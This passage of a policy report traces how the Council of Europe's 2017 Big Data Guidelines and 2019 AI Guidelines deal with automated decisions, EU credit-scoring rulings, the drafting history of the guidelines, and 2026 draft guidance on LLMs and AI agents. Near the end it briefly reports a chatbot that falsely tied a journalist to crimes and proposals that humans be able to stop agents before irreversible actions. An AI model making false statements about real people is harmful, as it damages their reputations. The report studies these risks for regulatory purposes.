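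Paragraph 7.3 of the adopted Guidelines keeps the duty Rouvroy criticised, which covers "the reasoning underlying the processing". The explanatory report to Convention 108+, in a passage quoted by de Hert and Papakonstantinou, also says that people should be entitled to know this reasoning and its consequences, particularly where algorithms make automated decisions. Paragraph 7.2 of the Guidelines comes closest to Rouvroy's alternative, but it refers to circumstances concerning the data and does not give the person a right to hear how the caseworker weighed them.

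Paragraph 7.5 is closer to her proposals. She wanted the burden of proof to shift to those who use automated systems when indirect discrimination is suspected or when the system is plainly opaque. Under the Guidelines, opacity alone is not enough. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 already shifted the burden once a claimant had established facts from which discrimination "may be presumed". Paragraph 7.5 uses almost the same words, so its resemblance to her proposals does not prove that her report was the source.

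Rouvroy's preference for individual reasons is persuasive in the warehouse worker's case, because he can respond to a statement about his own life more easily than to one about a model. But individual reasons would be a poor replacement for an explanation of the processing, so he needs both. A caseworker can write sincere individual reasons for each of the 220 honest claimants born abroad without noticing that the software sent her too many of them.

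### Do people correct algorithmic advice?

Later research supports part of Rouvroy's prediction. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, choices were less biased by gender, though the participants' own biases still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

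*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more hopeful evidence from real decisions at a child maltreatment hotline in the United States. Call workers there saw a risk score before deciding whether to refer a report for investigation, and a technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval, which is the kind of extra effort that Rouvroy expected to discourage people from overriding.

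The two results are compatible. The hotline workers had other information about each report, so they could notice when a wrong score didn't fit it. Our caseworker can do the same when she reads about the fire. Discrimination is harder to see from one file, because each recommendation can look reasonable while the pattern across 500 of them is unfair. The freedom that paragraph 7.4 gives decision-makers to depart from a score is therefore better suited to catching individual mistakes than bias. The duty to disprove discrimination under paragraph 7.5 matters more for bias, because it makes the controller look at the whole set of decisions.

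Neither study settles how benefits staff would behave. The first was an experiment, so a wrong choice did not put the participants' jobs at risk, and the second covered one service with trained workers. An office could learn how its own staff behave by recording how often they depart from the score and how those cases turn out.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has since made such records legally important in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A German applicant was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

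The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

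The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. It concerned a private agency and contracts, so it less certainly applies to a benefits office that runs its own software, though the reasoning would fit. If caseworkers had departed from the score in only 3 of 500 cases, the warehouse worker could argue that the software had in effect decided, whereas 200 departures would let the office argue that the caseworkers had.

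In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

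This undermines Rouvroy's view that the duty to explain processing is unrealistic. The office may be unable to describe how the software found its patterns, but it can recalculate the score with one address instead of three and tell the man that it falls from 87 to 52, so that he knows what to dispute. Rouvroy's objection still applies in part, because he would not learn why moving house should count against anyone. The simulation interface in paragraph 5.1 uses a similar idea before the person consents.

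The Court also set a rule for trade secrets that resembles the confidential annex in paragraph 3.3. A controller that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

Article 15 of the GDPR provides the right to this explanation and ties it to automated decisions. If the caseworker makes up her own mind, the man may not be able to rely on it. Paragraph 7.3 of the Guidelines still covers him, but it is not legally binding.

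### Has the EU changed Article 22?

As of early December 2026, the EU was still negotiating a proposal to amend Article 22. The European Commission made the proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The campaign network European Digital Rights objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

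The member states may not accept the change to the structure of Article 22. An early draft of their position appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists new rules on sensitive data and AI training among the position's contents and does not mention Article 22. Talks between the institutions can start only when the Parliament also has a position. That may take a while, because a split in its largest political group, the EPP, has paused the Parliament's own negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation.

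## How did the 2017 Guidelines prepare the ground for the Committee's work on AI?

The Committee adopted its AI Guidelines on 25 January 2019, two years and two days after the 2017 Guidelines. Only paragraph 1.4 mentions the earlier text, citing its guidance on risk assessment as the basis for taking "a wider view of the possible outcomes of data processing". Several other provisions resemble the 2017 ones, probably in part because Mantelero drafted the 2017 Guidelines and then wrote the report on which the AI Guidelines build.

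### Mantelero's report on AI

Mantelero wrote the report in 2018 and revised it in January 2019. The Council of Europe's 2019 booklet *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* contains both the report and the adopted guidelines.

He treated Big Data analytics and machine learning as the latest products of a single development. Organisations had gained more bandwidth, storage and computing power, and were recording much more of daily life as data. Software could then extract new knowledge from that data. On this account, AI was not an entirely new subject for the Committee. For example, the night nurse would pay more whether the lender's clusters came from a statistical program or a machine-learning model.

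Mantelero cited the 2017 Guidelines when he argued that data protection alone does not cover all of AI's effects on society. He wanted regulation to rest on social and ethical values, risk assessment and participation, all of which appear under the first two headings of the Guidelines. He preferred broad principles to detailed legislation because he thought that legislation reacted too slowly to technological change and that principles left room for local differences.

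The report leaves out questions specific to employment, criminal justice and other sectors because Convention 108 concerns data processing in general. The 2019 AI Guidelines are therefore as broad as the 2017 text, whose breadth Mantelero had called its main limitation.

### What the states asked to change

The Council of Europe's first *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is dated 17 October. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains comments from Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Portugal and Switzerland. Latvia expected the Committee to approve the draft at its plenary of 20 to 22 November, but the Council of Europe's revised *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed on 30 November.

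Some of the changes weakened the text. In the first draft, individuals and communities had "the right to freely decide" what role AI should play in decisions affecting whole groups. Switzerland asked whether the Committee meant a right or only a call to involve people in the debate, and the adopted text has only the call (3.8). The first draft also recommended that developers adopt forms of risk assessment in which affected groups take part. Germany changed "adopted" to "considered", the November draft kept this change, and the final text uses "encouraged" (2.7).

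Other changes gave people more protection. Switzerland wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI application and to have a right to object to technologies that influence their opinions and personal development, and it asked for a point on education. All three are in the adopted text (2.11, 2.12 and 3.9). Italy asked for users to have constant control over the purposes and effects of AI systems. This request became "meaningful control" by data subjects (1.6).

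In the first draft, supervisory authorities were to adopt "forms of algorithm vigilance". Latvia's authority said it did not know whether this meant new duties that it had no means to carry out. The final text assigns this vigilance to developers, manufacturers and service providers (2.10) and recommends that authorities have enough resources to support and monitor it (3.3).

Estonia proposed that controllers consult the supervisory authority only about serious risks that they could not reduce by reasonable means, but the final text has no such limit (3.5). Where the text did change in line with a request, this suggests that the comment had an effect but does not prove it, because delegates could also have raised the same points at the plenary.

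The most noticeable change to the paragraph that cites the 2017 Guidelines is a reference to democracy, added after 30 November. In both drafts, the assessment covered fundamental or human rights and "collective social and ethical values". In the final version, it covers human rights, "the functioning of democracies" and social and ethical values. The comments do not explain the addition, which none of the six states had requested.

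The addition matters for harms that are hard to find in any one person's case. Suppose a campaign uses software to send each voter a different promise. Perhaps no voter suffers discrimination or loses money, but voters can no longer compare the promises the campaign has made to different people. An assessor could have treated this as a social effect under the 2017 Guidelines, but the 2019 AI Guidelines make it harder to overlook.

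The same edit removed the word "collective", which had echoed the "collective dimension" in paragraph 2.3 of the 2017 Guidelines. This matters little to a reader who follows the citation back to the earlier text, but someone who reads only the 2019 AI Guidelines will find less about groups.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2017 Guidelines | 2019 AI Guidelines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Governments take a precautionary approach when they regulate (2.1); controllers adopt preventive policies (2.2) | Developers, manufacturers and service providers take a precautionary approach (2.2) | Kept for industry, dropped for governments |
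| Scope of assessment | Legal, social and ethical impact, including the collective dimension (2.3) | Human rights, the functioning of democracies, social and ethical values (1.4) | Kept, with democracy added and "collective" dropped |
| Participation | Governments encourage the involvement of affected individuals and groups (2.7) | Encouragement for assessments in which affected individuals and groups take part (2.7) | Kept, and still weak |
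| By-design measures and minimisation | Less redundant or marginal data, no hidden bias (4.2); a trial on limited data (4.3) | The same aims in all phases (2.3, 2.4); checks on accuracy as new data arrive; synthetic data as an option | Extended, but the small trial dropped |
| Freedom not to follow a recommendation | Decision-makers may depart from it "on the basis of reasonable arguments" (7.4) | Policy makers preserve this freedom (3.4) | Kept, without the condition |

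The largest change concerns who should take precautions. In 2017 the Committee addressed this guidance to the Parties. The October 2018 draft addressed it to AI developers, and the November draft added manufacturers and service providers. The 2019 AI Guidelines do not mention precaution in their guidance for legislators.

This partly answers ITIF's objection that precaution leads governments to restrict useful technology. A company that takes precautions with its own product does not stop anyone else from selling theirs. But the company also decides how much precaution is enough, and it loses sales if it delays a product. A government has no direct interest in the sale and can apply one standard to every competitor. The 2017 Guidelines still recommend the precautionary approach to the Parties, and the later text recommends it to industry.

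The October and November drafts recommended starting with "a restricted amount of training data", which resembles the limited test in paragraph 4.3 of the 2017 Guidelines. The final text omits this phrase and keeps only the later step of monitoring accuracy. A developer following the final text could train on all the available data from the start, as long as they had critically assessed how much was necessary.

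The 2019 AI Guidelines are better on human judgment than the 2017 Guidelines. Paragraph 3.4 identifies overreliance on AI and the fear of challenging its suggestions as threats to human autonomy, much as Rouvroy had argued in 2016. It also drops the 2017 condition that required caseworkers to justify departing from a score. But the paragraph appears in the guidance for policy makers, so a benefits office may see it as a matter for the legislature.

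### What was new in 2019

"Algorithm vigilance" means watching for harmful effects over the whole life of a system. Controllers already had to review their assessments regularly under the 2017 Guidelines (2.9), but the 2019 AI Guidelines extend the responsibility to the companies that build and supply the system. A footnote cites an international conference of data protection commissioners and Mantelero's AI report as sources for the idea, so it has documented sources besides the 2017 text.

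The housing benefit office shows why the supplier's role matters. Suppose the city changes its rules so that shift workers report their income every week. Irregular income now appears in thousands of honest claims, but the software still treats it as a sign of fraud. The office may notice only that it has more cases to investigate. A supplier with customers in ten cities could see that scores had risen only in this one and look for the cause.

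The supplier might also cause a problem by selling the same model to a city with a different housing market. Where most tenants have one-year leases, three addresses in two years would be a much weaker sign of anything unusual. Paragraph 2.5 of the 2019 AI Guidelines covers this risk of "de-contextualised" models, meaning models used in a setting or for a purpose they were not designed for.

Public procurement gives the city some power over these problems. Under the October draft, buyers "could" require transparency and prior assessment from suppliers. Germany wanted protection for business secrets, while Switzerland wanted transparency to cover the algorithms and the checks to continue periodically after the purchase. The adopted paragraph 3.2 uses "should", adds a duty of vigilance for suppliers and makes an exception for confidentiality protected by law.

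This is probably the most useful addition for the warehouse worker, because the city is in the best position to demand explanations from the supplier before it signs the contract. The provision doesn't help the nurse, because her lender is a private buyer.

The 2019 AI Guidelines do not carry over the 2017 provision on open data. Neither of the two drafts had a provision on it, and none of the six states asked for one. The town that published its residents' records would find nothing in the 2019 Guidelines about merging data sets, even though a developer could use those records to train a model.

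### Did the Committee need a second text?

De Hert and Papakonstantinou thought the Committee had poorly explained the need for a second set of guidelines, and that people should read the two together. Their criticism is fair, because the introduction to the 2019 AI Guidelines describes the benefits and dangers of AI but does not identify anything the 2017 Guidelines had failed to cover. De Hert and Papakonstantinou also expected the term "Big Data" to disappear as such processing, perhaps including AI, became routine. If so, the Committee could have revised the 2017 text instead of writing another.

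The 2017 Guidelines mainly address controllers. A company that builds a model and sells it may never be the controller of its customers' data, yet its choices about training data and design affect every customer. The 2019 AI Guidelines cover those choices by addressing developers and manufacturers directly. This was a good reason for a new text, although the Committee did not give it.

The advice to read the two texts together is sound, because the 2019 AI Guidelines depend on the 2017 Guidelines for their procedure. The 2019 Guidelines recommend an assessment but do not set out the three tasks of identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring the measures. They also omit the 2017 recommendation to publish the results and the confidential annex for trade secrets, which would be useful to a city negotiating with a supplier. They do not cover consent or anonymisation, or shift the burden of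 proof when there are signs of discrimination.

The 2017 Guidelines and the later text conflict on whether a caseworker who departs from a score must give reasons. A manager could demand reasons under paragraph 7.4 of the 2017 Guidelines, and the caseworker could reply that paragraph 3.4 of the later text has no such condition. Neither text contains a rule on which should prevail.

### Influence on other Council of Europe texts

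In their first documented use, the 2017 Guidelines served as a reference for terms, a more modest role than a model for policy. This was in April 2017, in the media committee's opinion on the draft recommendation about culture. The Council of Europe's *CDMSI comments on the Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers* (2017) asked the drafters to align their definition of Big Data with Section III(a) of the Guidelines, replace the undefined term "management" with "processing", and refer to the Council of Europe's 2010 recommendation on profiling.

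The Council of Europe issued a new recommendation on profiling in 2021. Like the 2017 Guidelines, it concerns predictions about people based on patterns in data. But any text on profiling would have to deal with such predictions, so this similarity is weak evidence that the Guidelines influenced the recommendation.

### Guidance on large language models

The Committee has since turned to large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of a sentence. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Convention 108* (2025), the June 2025 plenary endorsed an expert report on LLMs and adopted guidelines on Article 11 of the modernised treaty, which deals with exceptions.

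*Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025) describes a kind of harm that the 2017 Guidelines were not designed for. A chatbot wrongly linked a German journalist to crimes that he had only reported on. LLMs represent words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The journalist's name had appeared repeatedly in articles about criminal trials, so the model associated him with the crimes.

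The nurse and the journalist are both harmed by a pattern in data that may be entirely correct. The lender applies a prediction about a group to the nurse, whereas the chatbot makes a false statement about the journalist himself. A test for bias between neighbourhoods would not detect that false statement.

Barberá and Popa-Fabre also interviewed technology companies, auditors, regulators and researchers. They found fragmented procedures and few formal assessments of privacy risks, and called for a method that covers the whole life of a system. The Committee discussed the subject again in November 2025 and adopted its work programme for 2026 to 2029, according to the Council of Europe's *49th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2025).

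The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (12 May 2026) turns the experts' proposal into four steps: identify, assess, mitigate and monitor. These closely resemble the three tasks in paragraph 2.5 of the 2017 Guidelines. The draft also covers the inference of sensitive facts from ordinary data, as paragraph 4.4 did.

However, the draft does not mention the 2017 Guidelines and refers only to the Committee's "previous work". A footnote mark follows these words, but the draft's first footnote is about a different subject, so a reference may be missing. The draft cites Article 10.2 of Convention 108+ as the basis for the four steps. That article requires controllers to examine the likely impact of processing before they start. Mantelero had tied the 2017 text to a draft of the same treaty, so the similarity could come from the treaty and does not show that the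 drafters copied the earlier guidelines.

The Committee's thinking has changed in two respects. The 2019 AI Guidelines suggested synthetic data, which a model generates to imitate real records, as a way to use less personal data. The 2026 draft warns that such data can still reproduce sensitive patterns and help to re-identify people. The draft also says that completing an assessment does not make processing legitimate, and that the organisation should redesign the system or not start at all if mitigation is not enough. The 2017 procedure has no explicit instruction to stop.

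The 2026 draft also returns in part to open data. In 2017 the Committee advised the bodies that publish records, whereas the new draft covers developers who collect publicly available material on a large scale, often without enough transparency or a proper legal basis. It also cites research on using LLMs to identify anonymous people online. This research strengthens the case for the regular reviews of re-identification risk in paragraph 6.4 of the 2017 Guidelines.

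### The AI treaty and the next plenary

The May 2026 draft cites the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a separate treaty, and HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These citations show that the treaty influenced the Committee's new guidance, but not that the 2017 Guidelines influenced the treaty or HUDERIA.

HUDERIA's analysis of risks in their context and its process for involving the people concerned also resemble paragraphs 2.5 and 2.7 of the 2017 Guidelines. The treaty's aim of protecting democracy matches the words that the Committee added in the winter of 2018–19. But protecting democracy is one of the Council of Europe's general aims, and risk analysis and consultation are common in impact assessments of all kinds. Only a citation or a drafting record could establish that the 2017 Guidelines were the source.

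A further draft followed on 26 August 2026. According to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), it has a section on AI agents, which choose a sequence of steps and use software tools to carry them out. The draft would have a person review any action with significant or irreversible effects before the agent takes it, with real authority to pause, override or reverse it. The 2017 Guidelines were based on the assumption that software would make a recommendation and a person would then act. An agent can act first, like the airport system that Rouvroy described, so a person's freedom to disagree is of little use unless they can also stop the agent.

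Rijo reported that the Committee planned to adopt the LLM guidelines at its November plenary. However, the Council of Europe's report of the June meeting listed guidelines on neuroscience for adoption in November and the LLM draft only for further discussion. The plenary was due to take place in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2026, and no published outcome had been found by early December.
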